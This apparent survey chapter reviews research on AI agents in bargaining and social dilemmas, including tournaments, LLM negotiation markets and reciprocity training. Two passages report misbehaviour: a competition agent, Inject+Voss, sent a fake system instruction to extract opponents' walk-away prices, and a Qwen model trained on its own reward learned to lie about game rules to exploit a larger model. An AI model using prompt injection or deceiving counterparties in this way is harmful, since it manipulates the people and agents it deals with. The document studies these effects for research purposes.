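| **Ana** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| **Ben** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

If Ana and Ben each take one of every item, both get 5. If Ana takes both books and a hat, and Ben takes both balls and the other hat, she gets 9 and he gets 7. Their total of 16 is the highest possible, so the equal split, which totals 10, has a joint efficiency of 63%.

Ana doesn't know that Ben wants the balls, but she can guess it if he keeps asking for them. He can also mislead her by pretending to want the books, then "giving them up" in exchange for something he does want. In Lewis and colleagues' study, players negotiated in free text, and some agents trained by reinforcement learning learned this trick, using items that were worth nothing to them.

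Later researchers replaced the free text with alternating offers, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it, proposes a different one or walks away. They also gave the players outside options. If Ben would get 6 by walking away, he prefers that to the equal split, but he still prefers the deal that gives him 7.

Ana and Ben's game has 27 possible divisions, so ten offers can form about 200 trillion sequences. As with haggling over a price, a solver would need a simplified version of the game, but a reinforcement learner can play the full game many times.

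### A tournament of prompted models and learned policies

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, compares three kinds of agent in a game of this type: language models prompted with a description of the game, two policies learned through different methods of self-play, and fixed rules.

- Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) trains two networks for each player. One learns the best reply to the opponent's play so far, and the other learns to imitate the average of the player's own past best replies.
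- Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) penalises a learner for straying from a reference strategy, which stops two learners from chasing each other in circles. When play settles down, the resulting strategy becomes the new reference and the process starts again.

Like many solvers, both methods have their best theoretical support in two-player zero-sum games, so neither comes with a guarantee in bargaining.

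To compare the agents, Smithline and colleagues used a meta-game in which two players each choose an agent to bargain for them. The average payoffs from games between each pair of agents form a table small enough to solve for an equilibrium. An agent's regret is the payoff a player would lose by choosing it instead of the equilibrium choice.

In this invented example of the measure, a yielding agent accepts any offer better than its outside option of 3, a firm agent walks away from very lopsided offers, and a tough agent makes lopsided demands and never concedes. Each cell gives the payoff to the agent on the left.

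| | Against yielding | Against firm | Against tough |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yielding** | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| **Firm** | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| **Tough** | 9 | 3 | 3 |

In one equilibrium, both people send the firm agent and get 8 each. The tough agent would get only 3 against a firm one, so its regret at this equilibrium is 5. The yielding agent would also get 8, so it has no regret, even though a tough agent would take advantage of it. Low regret therefore doesn't prove that an agent is hard to exploit.

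Smithline and colleagues found large differences between the actual agents.

| Agent | Regret at the equilibrium |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | **0.84** |
| R-NaD | 3.21 |
| NFSP | 18.35 |
| Other language models | about 15 to 29 |

The best agent was o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025 that was trained to reason at length before it answers. It did better than both learned policies, R-NaD and NFSP. R-NaD did far better than the remaining language models, and NFSP did about as badly as those models. The choice of model or training method therefore mattered more than whether the agent was a language model or a learned policy.

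R-NaD was the only strong reply to o3-mini among the other agents, probably because a competent opponent punishes both accepting too early and holding out too long. Suppose Ana has an outside option of 3 and Ben offers her a deal worth 4. If she accepts too early, she may give up a deal worth 7, and if she holds out too long, Ben may walk away and leave her with 3. R-NaD learned what holding out was worth by playing many games against an opponent that improved as it did. A prompted model has to estimate this from general knowledge, and o3-mini seems to have been much better at it than the other prompted models. Self-play alone is not enough, because NFSP also practised against itself and was not a strong reply to o3-mini.

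One of the fixed rules, called "tough", took advantage of some of the language models by bargaining rigidly. Suppose Ben's agent always demands both balls, both hats and one book, which are worth 9 to him, and leaves Ana a book worth 4. If Ana is certain that the agent will never change its demand, her best choice is to accept, because her outside option is worth only 3. But if her agent always gives in to such demands, everyone who bargains with her has a reason to make them. Two tough agents would both end up with their outside options, so the rule works well only while enough opponents give in.

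The agents in this tournament could make offers, accept them or walk away, but they could not talk. The low regret of o3-mini therefore shows that a language model can choose good offers, but the tournament did not test whether conversation would have improved the results. In the earlier table, o3-mini belongs in the column for agents without a message channel. The environment in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* would make it easier to compare results with and without conversation, because it separates binding offers from natural-language messages. An experimenter could block the messages and still allow the offers.

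The regret figures also depend on which agents took part. A policy trained to beat o3-mini might have exposed weaknesses that none of these opponents did.

### Stronger models

The language models in that tournament date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports a newer test with over 30 models and more than 5,000 games, some with up to ten players. The players divided items, negotiated treaties or decided together how to spend a public budget. More capable models, as rated by people comparing answers on the LMArena website, achieved higher joint efficiency. They also extracted more from weaker opponents, and the shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the capability range of current frontier models.

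A stronger agent on one side can increase the total payoff while making the other side worse off. If Ana and Ben move from the equal split to the division that Ben's tough agent demands, their total rises from 10 to 13, but Ana's payoff falls from 5 to 4. In the newer test, treaty bargaining was more stable than the other two games when the agents differed in ability.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget did not reliably improve their bargaining, which suggests that long reasoning does not fully explain o3-mini's success. Training a model to reason may still help, even if letting the same model reason for longer does not.

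*LLM Rationalis?* (2025), by contrast, found that stronger models were not better at bargaining. But it tested only four small models from one company (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini), so it was much less likely to detect a trend than a study of over 30 models.

### Learned policies and statistical agents alongside people

An agent that bargains well with copies of itself may do badly with people, who have their own ideas about what is fair. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models for Game-Theoretic Opponent Modeling*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested learned policies with human partners in a version of the books, hats and balls game.

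Their method builds a pool of strategies. At each stage, it estimates how the strategies do against each other, as Smithline and colleagues did with their agents, and chooses a mixture of them. It then trains a new strategy to do well against that mixture and adds it to the pool. One way to choose the mixture is to maximise Nash welfare.

The agents also search ahead during play, considering how their partner might reply to each offer. This is difficult when the partner's values are private. For example, Ben's best offer depends on whether Ana wants the books or the hats, which he doesn't know. Li and colleagues train a neural network to guess the hidden values from the offers so far. The search draws several guesses from the network and looks for a move that works well across them.

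In games with people, these agents achieved a total payoff and Nash welfare comparable to those in games between people. An agent can thus reach good deals with people without being able to explain its offers or persuade in words. However, a comparable total doesn't show how the human and the agent split it.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, purpose-built statistical agents earned more than either people or language models. They used Bayesian inference, a method for revising probabilities given new evidence, and proposed trades that strongly favoured themselves. Other players often rejected these proposals, but the gains from accepted trades more than made up for the rejections. In the medium-complexity version of the game, the statistical agents reached up to 80% of the theoretical maximum, compared with 62% for language models and 59% for people.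 Aggressive offers may have worked partly because there were several players to trade with. With only one possible partner, a rejected proposal can end the negotiation.

### Language models and bargaining theory

For bargaining over a single item with no private information, theory gives an exact price to compare with a language agent's. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which a buyer and a seller take turns making offers. Each round of delay shrinks the seller's gain to a fraction *δ*ₛ of its previous value, and the buyer's to a fraction *δ*ᵦ. These fractions are called discount factors, and a more patient player has a higher one.

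Let *s* be the seller's share of the gains when it makes the offer, and *b* the buyer's share when it makes the offer. The seller has to give the buyer only as much as the buyer could get by waiting a round and making its own offer. The same applies when the buyer makes the offer, so

*s* = 1 − *δ*ᵦ*b* and *b* = 1 − *δ*ₛ*s*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*s* = (1 − *δ*ᵦ) / (1 − *δ*ᵦ*δ*ₛ)

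If both discount factors are 0.9, a seller who moves first gets 53% of the gains. If the buyer is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, the seller gets 71%. In both cases the buyer accepts at once. The seller's share doesn't depend on the seller's cost or the buyer's value.

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) compared this prediction with the behaviour of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model. Two copies of the model bargained over an item, each knowing the other's cost or value. When the experimenters varied the cost and held the value fixed, the seller's share of the gains stayed roughly constant, as the formula predicts. Moving first also gave the seller an advantage.

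The agents didn't receive discount factors, so Deng and colleagues inferred them from the prices. The inferred discount factor fell when the prompt described an agent as busy and keen to close quickly. This result is consistent with Rubinstein's theory, but also with simpler explanations. A model that habitually gave the first mover 55% of the gains would also produce a constant share, without reasoning about how delay reduces the gains.

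In other trials, the agents didn't know each other's numbers. They traded in about 92% of cases, usually when a trade was worthwhile. Prices differed from the midpoint between cost and value by an average of about 8.7% of the gap between them. Deng and colleagues contrast the 92% with a limit of about 74% from related theory. The figures are hard to compare because the 92% is a share of cases, while the 74% limits the share of the gains that traders can capture when costs and values are spread in an especially unfavourable way. With evenly spread values, that limit is about 84%. The agents also had no information about how likely different costs and values were, information that a theory of equilibrium with private information would need.

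These agents could not argue for a price either, because each message had to be an offer, a counteroffer, an acceptance, a rejection or a notice that the conversation was over. The agents also wrote private notes about their strategy, which the software removed before passing on the messages. In one game, the item cost the seller $1,000 and was worth $1,100 to the buyer. The seller opened at $2,000 and came down to $1,500, while the buyer bid $1,000 and then $1,050. The seller wrote in its private note that $1,050 was acceptable but asked for $1,200, which was more than the buyer could pay. They eventually reached a deal, but a less patient buyer might have left.

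The agents needed firm instructions to bargain even this well. In early versions of the experiment, they sometimes treated their minimum acceptable price as a target and compromised around it, so Deng and colleagues had to repeat in the prompt that the limit was absolute.

### Negotiating in free text

In *Language of Bargaining* (2023), Heddaya and colleagues had people negotiate the sale of a house. Some pairs could talk, and others could only exchange numbers. The average price was the same, but pairs who could talk were more likely to agree, made fewer offers, and settled on prices that varied less from pair to pair.

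*LLM Rationalis?* used the same two formats with language models. The house was worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer, so they could agree on any price in between. Across its experiments, the models tended to fix on prices near the ends of the possible range, whatever their bargaining position or information about the market. People adapted more smoothly and inferred more about the other side. Conversation can do little to help a model find a better price if it fixes on one regardless of the circumstances.

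In two larger experiments, language agents negotiated in free text, but neither experiment included a solver, a learned policy or a condition without text. The results can show which language agents do better, but not whether any of them would have done better by computing or learning a strategy.

The first was an international competition organised by MIT researchers, who recruited 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announced the study's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gives the total as over 180,000 negotiations. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods and gives detailed results for an earlier set of about 120,000.

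Each agent negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. They negotiated only the price of the chair, but the lease and the job offer had several terms, so both sides could gain by conceding on different terms. The organisers scored agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the total value they created, the impression they left on their counterpart and how quickly they reached agreement.

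Another language model, GPT-4.5, rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy). In all three scenarios, warm agents reached more deals and left a better impression. In the lease and job negotiations, they also created more value and earned more points for themselves. But when they reached a deal, they claimed less of its value than cold agents did. Dominant agents, which were more assertive, claimed more.

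Warm agents could earn more overall because they reached more deals. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 90% of the time and earns 50 points from each, while a cold one reaches a deal 60% of the time and earns 60 points from each. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, the warm agent averages 45 points and the cold one 36. In the competition, an agent called "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well on all the measures of value and on the impression it left.

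The warm wording itself may not have caused the extra deals. Agents told to be friendly may also make better offers or concede sooner, and the smaller shares that warm agents claimed suggest that some of them did. An experimenter could isolate the effect of tone by keeping every offer the same and rewriting only the surrounding text.

Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, the overall winner, NegoMate, followed instructions to analyse its role and goals, rank the issues by importance and set a point at which it would walk away. A solver needs the same information in numerical form before it can begin. NegoMate's success is therefore evidence for careful preparation at least as much as for skilful conversation.

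Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection against its opponents. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promising that Inject+Voss would not see the reply. Some agents complied and revealed the limits of what they would accept, which helped Inject+Voss claim more value. Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its instructions and its opponent's messages as text and may confuse the two. An agent that could only exchange prices would not have been vulnerable to it. A solver's strategy for a cheap-talk game would have revealed the information only if doing so was to its advantage.

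### A market with real goods

The second experiment used real belongings and real money. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees for *Project Deal* (2026) and gave each of them $100 to spend. Its language model, Claude, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then traded for each of them on the messaging system Slack. The agents had no fixed procedure for making offers and agreed to deals without consulting the employees. In the market whose results counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

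Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, differences in the models' results are unlikely to reflect differences between the people.

Opus, the stronger model, did better than Haiku on most measures. The same people completed about two more deals on average with an Opus agent than with a Haiku agent. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was only $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

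When Opus sells the bike for $27 more, the seller gains what the buyer loses, so these price differences don't make the market more efficient. Additional deals can create value, but some of Opus's extra deals may have been ones that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made with the same seller. Anthropic's comparison between models is therefore good evidence of bargaining power but much weaker evidence of joint efficiency.

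People with the weaker agent, Haiku, hardly noticed their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides, while people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

Instructions had less effect in Anthropic's market than in the MIT competition. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. After accounting for those prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of aggressive instructions on prices or on the chance of a sale. Smaller effects were detectable in the competition because it had far more negotiations and its participants wrote whole strategies instead of a few remarks about style. Putting off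 one partner may also matter less in a market with many others.

The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and the agents had to infer much of what their owners wanted. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. A solver could have made the same mistake, and someone would first have had to convert the interview into a numerical value for every item. The language agents could work directly from what people had said.

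## Agreements that a player would gain by breaking

A price agreed between a buyer and a seller usually binds them both, but players in a social dilemma can break any agreement they make, and each gains by doing so. The argument that talk adds nothing depends on every player keeping to its part of the plan, so it doesn't apply here. Still, talking may not make up for the lack of a binding commitment.

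In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) had pairs of people play this prisoner's dilemma once, for real money.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 12 |
| **You defect** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

As in any prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, here by 4 points. Cheap talk can change only what a player expects the partner to do, so two selfish players should defect after any conversation. A mediator can't help either, because a player told to cooperate gains 4 points by defecting instead. A solver will therefore return mutual defection, which gives each player 4 points, however much computing power it has.

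### Why people cooperate after talking

In experiments, people cooperate more when they can talk, even when each would gain by breaking an agreement to cooperate. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 measurements of how communication affects cooperation and found an average effect of *d* = 1.01, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within a group. If cooperativeness follows a bell curve, the average person in a group that talked is more cooperative than 84% of people in silent groups. David Sally's 1995 review of 35 years of experiments also found a large increase in cooperation. A paper by He et al., citing both reviews, put the average increase from talking face to face at 40 percentage points.

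Face-to-face discussion had a larger effect (*d* = 1.21) than written messages (*d* = 0.46). Language agents mostly exchange text, so the figure for written messages is the fairer comparison. Balliet also found that talking helped more in larger groups.

He and colleagues tried to find out which part of a conversation makes people cooperate. When pairs chose before they met, 21% of people cooperated. Sitting face to face in silence for ten seconds before choosing raised cooperation only slightly. It reached 43% when pairs talked for two minutes but could not promise anything about their choice, and 77% when they could talk freely for the same time.

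The 43% is perhaps the most surprising result, since those people had made no agreement. Many people are conditional cooperators, who will cooperate if they expect the other person to. Two minutes of conversation lets them judge whether the other person is one too. He and colleagues attribute about 74% of the total gain to this recognition and 26% to the commitment that a promise creates. Promises contributed to both parts, because most people kept them, which made a promise good evidence about the person making it. The split therefore depends on an analysis of what the subjects believed about each other.

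Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, explain promise-keeping by guilt aversion, the tendency to try to live up to what we think others expect of us. In the dilemma above, suppose Tom loses one point to guilt for every point by which he leaves Rosa short of what she expected. If Rosa cooperates and thinks Tom is 21% likely to do the same, she expects 1.7 points, so defecting is worth 12 − 1.7 = 10.3 to him, more than the 8 he gets by cooperating. If a promise has raised her estimate to 77%, she expects 6.2 points, and defecting is worth only 5.8 to him. For someone like Tom, the game has become a kind of stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a trusting cooperator, so talk can have the same effect on him as it does in the stag hunt.

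Guilt about disappointing others may not be the only reason people keep promises. *Why do people keep their promises* (Vanberg, 2008) describes an experiment designed to separate this guilt from a dislike of breaking a promise as such. Changes in what others expected could not account for the effect of promises, so the dislike of breaking a promise seems to matter. A later experiment in *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008) found more support for guilt than for an aversion to lying.

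The same experiment suggests that a "promise" button may be a poor substitute for conversation. It used a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then repay the trust or abuse it. When players could send only a bare, ready-made promise, they behaved much as they did without messages, while free-form messages worked far better.

A policy that learns only from its own payoff starts without any of these motives.

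### What repetition adds

Selfish players can also keep an agreement if they expect to meet again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *δ* of another one, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects from then on. Continued cooperation earns a player 8 per round, for an expected total of 8/(1 − *δ*). A player who defects now gets 12 once and 4 in every later round, for an expected total of 12 + 4*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good when *δ* ≥ 1/2.

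Always defecting also remains an equilibrium. With *δ* = 0.9, the first round has a tenth of the total weight. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

| | Partner reciprocates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You reciprocate** | 8, 8 | 3.6, 4.8 |
| **You always defect** | 4.8, 3.6 | 4, 4 |

This is a stag hunt, but a much less risky one than Aumann's. Reciprocating is worthwhile if the partner has at least a one-ninth chance of reciprocating, compared with seven-eighths in his game. (His objection still applies, since a player who plans to defect gets 4.8 from a trusting partner and 4 from a suspicious one.) So repetition turns a problem that talk can't solve into a problem of equilibrium selection, which talk often helps to solve.

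If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Permanent retaliation is harsh on a partner who defects by accident, and software agents break agreements by mistake as well as for gain.

Players have many strategies besides these two, and repeated games typically have many equilibria, often infinitely many. *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014) points out that this limits how much analysis alone can help a player decide what to do against an unfamiliar partner.

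*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) tested 25 algorithms in a wide range of repeated two-player games. Regret minimisation, the core technique of champion poker programs, did badly. The best algorithm was S++, which first computes a set of strategies from the description of the game. Some of them reciprocate, each aiming for a different compromise between the players. S++ also keeps an aspiration level, the average payoff it currently treats as achievable. For a few rounds it follows one of the strategies that could meet this level, then it moves the level part of the way towards the average payoff it earned. If the level is 10, the strategy earns 6 and the adjustment is 10% of the gap, the new level is 9.6.

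S++ learned to cooperate with copies of itself but not with people. In a first study, people and S++ both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. Crandall and colleagues then added signals to create S#. Each of its strategies comes with phrases from a fixed list that announce a plan or respond to what the partner just did. S# also favours strategies that fit the partner's latest proposal.

In the final study, 66 people played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants could not tell S# from a human partner, although it sent more threats and expressions of hatred, and less praise, than people did.

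Pairs of S++ agents, which exchanged no messages, cooperated about as often as people who could talk, and pairs of S# agents cooperated more often. Crandall and colleagues attribute the gap between people and S# to the fact that people often abandoned cooperation after it was working and many broke their word. S# bases its messages on what it is about to do, so it usually follows the plans it proposes. Crandall and colleagues estimate that people would have done nearly as well as S# if they had been equally loyal and honest.

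Words therefore mattered most when one of the players was a person. A later study, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, also reports that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk to them, but does substantially better with machines like itself.

The fixed phrases in these games worked much better than the bare promises in the trust game, probably because the two kinds of message served different purposes. In a one-off game, the listener has to decide whether to trust the speaker. In a repeated game, she will soon find out whether he meant what he said, but she also needs to know which plan he is proposing, and a stock phrase can convey that.

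### Symbols without a built-in meaning

The designers of S# wrote its phrases and programmed how they connect to its behaviour. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) studied whether reinforcement learners would develop meaningful messages on their own. They used a version of the game with books, hats and balls, replacing these with peppers, cherries and strawberries. Two agents took turns proposing how to divide the items until one accepted the other's latest proposal or they reached a turn limit, set at random between four and ten.

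The experimenters could open or close two channels. One showed each agent the other's proposals, which became binding once accepted. The other carried strings of up to six arbitrary symbols, a form of cheap talk. When the proposal channel was closed, an agent could accept a proposal but not see it. Selfish agents learned from their own reward, and prosocial agents from the sum of both agents' rewards.

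| Joint efficiency | No channel | Symbols only | Proposals only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish pair** | 77% | 75% | 87% | 87% |
| **Prosocial pair** | 95% | **99%** | 93% | 92% |

Selfish agents gained from seeing proposals but not from the symbols, and their messages mostly repeated a single symbol. Prosocial agents did best with symbols alone. To check what the symbols meant, Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the agents' private values from their messages. With prosocial pairs, it guessed the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time (chance was 20%), but the first agent's only 26% of the time. The second agent had learned to disclose its values, and the first had learned to listen and work out the best division. With selfish pairs, the classifier did little better than chance for either agent.

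Prosocial pairs did slightly worse with both channels open than with neither. Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents settled for the proposals, whose meaning was clear from the start, and never developed meanings for the symbols. An additional channel can thus interfere with learning even when all the agents have the same interests.

The selfish agents' failure to communicate may not be due to their selfishness alone. Cao and colleagues connect it to Crawford and Sobel's theory, but that theory rules out informative messages only when interests diverge enough. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, a selfish sender with a moderate bias did learn to inform its receiver. Part of the difficulty in the fruit game may therefore be establishing a code in the first place. The result also depends on the rules. When agents always had the full ten turns, selfish pairs reached 74% with symbols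 and only 23% with no channel, and it is unclear whether information or something else about the longer game caused the difference.

In another experiment, one agent learned by playing against a community of ten partners. When only one partner was prosocial and the agents could exchange nothing but proposals, a selfish agent that moved first earned 81% of its maximum against the prosocial partner. This rose to 96% when the partners carried name tags. The selfish agent used the tags to recognise the prosocial partner and exploit it, whereas people who recognise cooperative partners mainly cooperate with them.

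### Language models trained on their own rewards

Cao and colleagues' agents had no memory of earlier games. The researchers suspected that selfish agents would have more reason to send meaningful messages if they met repeatedly, because each could punish a partner whose words and proposals didn't match. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, built a game with these features and trained language models to play it.

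The game, Trust-and-Split, lasts ten rounds. In each round two players divide ten coins:

1. Each player receives a private hand, which is rock, paper or scissors. The player whose hand wins values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1. Neither can tell which it is without learning the other's hand.
2. Each player sends one message, in turn. It can contain anything, including a lie.
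3. Both players simultaneously claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, they share the coins in proportion to the claims.
4. Both players see the hands and the claims before the next round begins.

If both tell the truth and the player with the winning hand takes everything, one gets 100 and the other 0, so over many rounds they average 50 each. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

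Within a single round it always pays to claim everything. A player with the losing hand who does so gains 5 points and costs its partner 50. A lie can pay more: if the partner believes that it has lost and claims nothing, the liar gets 10 points instead of 0. But the partner will see the hands afterwards and can claim everything from then on, which costs the liar an average of 22.5 points in each later round. With an open-ended game, honesty is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least 31%. A solver looking for the best equilibrium would find it. (The fixed length of ten rounds should in theory undo this, but Piche and colleagues found no difference in practice between fixed and random lengths.)

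Piche and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in Trust-and-Split, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a game of dividing items without messages. The method plays several games with the same sequence of hands and makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the games where it scored above the average of the others. Every model ended up playing greedily in every game. Before training, all the models cooperated to some extent in the prisoner's dilemma, presumably because of what they had absorbed from human writing, but training removed this cooperation.

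In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands, then both claimed all the coins. They averaged 27.5, which they could have got by splitting the coins equally without talking. The messages were accurate but had no effect on the outcome because neither agent was going to act on them, so neither lost anything by being honest.

The agents had a reason to lie only when their partner took their messages into account. In a separate experiment, Piche and colleagues used the same ordinary method to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a fixed partner, GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model. After roughly 50 training steps, the small model began to win at its partner's expense. One of its tactics was to misstate the rules. When it had scissors and its partner had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more,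 and that its partner should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Its written reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but not the possibility that the small model was deceiving it.

Anyone who knew the rules of rock, paper, scissors could have detected this lie, and a player following a solver's strategy would have ignored it. However, GPT-OSS-120B ran at low reasoning effort and might have caught the lie at a higher setting. A single training run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, produced the same kind of exploitation. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones may be harder to fool.

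### Training an agent to reciprocate

One way to avoid greedy play is to reward each agent for the sum of both scores, as Cao and colleagues did with their prosocial agents. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 49.9 with each other, almost the maximum. But they had learned to cooperate with everyone, so when paired with an agent trained on its own reward, they got 17.5 and their partner got 50.6.

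Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate only with partners who do the same. They adapted Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping, which is reinforcement learning that takes account of how one's own actions change what the other player learns or does. After each game, the method calculates a credit for the agent's behaviour in each round *t*:

credit = *A*₁(*t*) + *βγA*₂(*t*) × [*γA*₁(*t* − 1) + *γ*²*A*₁(*t* − 2) + …]

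If the credit is positive, training makes that behaviour more likely in the same situation, and if it is negative, less likely.

- *A*₁(*t*) is the agent's advantage, meaning how much more it earned from round *t* onwards than in comparable games. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses this term alone.
- *A*₂(*t*) is the partner's advantage from the same round onwards.
- The sum in brackets adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, so it is positive if the agent has been doing well lately. The discount factor *γ*, slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight.
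- *β* sets the strength of the whole second term. With *β* = 0 the method reduces to the ordinary one.

Suppose *β* is 1 and *γ* is 0.9. A generous move takes 1 point of advantage from the agent and gives its partner 5, and a greedy move does the reverse. The sum in brackets is 2 if the agent has been doing well and −2 if it has been doing badly.

| Credit for the move | Ordinary method | After doing well | After doing badly |
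|---|---|---|---|
| **Generous** | −1 | **+8** | −10 |
| **Greedy** | +1 | −8 | **+10** |

The ordinary method always pushes the agent toward greed. The extra term pushes it toward generosity after good treatment and greed after bad treatment, which is close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. The derivation assumes that the partner tends to choose whatever gives it more reward, so if treating the agent well brings generosity in return, the partner will come to treat it well. An earlier method, LOLA, also learned tit-for-tat by modelling how the partner learns, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which is far too fast for a language model.

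Piche and colleagues trained Qwen with Advantage Alignment eight times from different random seeds. The agent played an average of half its practice games against an older version of itself, to stop it from adapting only to its latest version. These are the average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward, with itself | 27.5 | 27.5 |
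| Summed rewards, with itself | **49.9** | **49.9** |
| Advantage Alignment, with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Summed rewards against own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment against own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment against summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The reciprocating agent is somewhat less efficient when paired with a copy of itself, but it is much better protected against exploitation. Against a greedy partner, it scores only 1.3 points less than it would by being greedy itself. It does take advantage of partners who cooperate unconditionally. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent on its own reward against a fixed copy of the reciprocating agent, the new agent could not exploit it and learned to cooperate.

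The average of 41.6 includes two runs, out of eight, that collapsed into greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 46. In the failed runs, the model's text gradually degenerated until it often broke the required format. The method also failed in all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, though nobody had tuned the settings for it. Training requires the partner's rewards as well as the agent's own. A company can supply both when it trains two copies of its own model, but rival companies would have to share theirs. Once trained, the agent needs only what it can observe in the game.

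Training, rather than language, made these agents cooperate. In the item-division game, which had no messages and let both players see each other's values, agents trained with Advantage Alignment reached about 86% of the maximum total payoff, compared with about 65% for greedy agents. In Trust-and-Split, where the values were private, the players needed information from the messages to allocate the coins, and the training gave them a reason to act on it. Without the extra training term, the same model scored 29.0 with the same message channel.

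Instructing a model in words worked less well than training it. Piche and colleagues also prompted an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, defining cooperation and defection for each game. The model did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not achieve robust cooperation in the other two games.

### Contracts that change the payoffs

Players who can't trust each other's promises can sometimes make those promises binding. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let reinforcement learners sign contracts that transfer reward between them depending on their actions. The agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes the reward for each one.

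In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section, a contract could require a player who defects to give the other player 6 points. If both defect, the transfers cancel.

| With the contract | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 8, 8 | 6, 6 |
| **You defect** | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does, and any payment above 4 has the same effect. Both players want to sign, because they get 8 each with the contract and 4 each without it. The contract works even if the players feel no guilt, never meet again and don't believe each other's promises.

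Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general result for games in which one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or reject it. If everyone can see the whole state of the game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium in which players act rationally at each step has the highest possible total payoff. The others will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than rejecting it, so the proposer keeps all of the gain from the contract and wants that gain to be as large as possible.

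This produces an efficient but very unequal result. In the example, the proposer could add a signing fee of 4. The other player would then end up with 4, the same as without a contract, and the proposer with 12. If several agents can propose contracts, the division may be fairer, but efficiency is no longer guaranteed.

Contracts can also support arrangements that promises alone would not. In one test game, cars approach a merge with an ambulance behind them. For each moment of delay, the ambulance loses 100 points and a car loses 1. Letting the ambulance through is much better overall, but the cars only lose by it, so a selfish driver has no reason to agree to a request without payment. Learners with contracts did significantly better in this game than learners without them.

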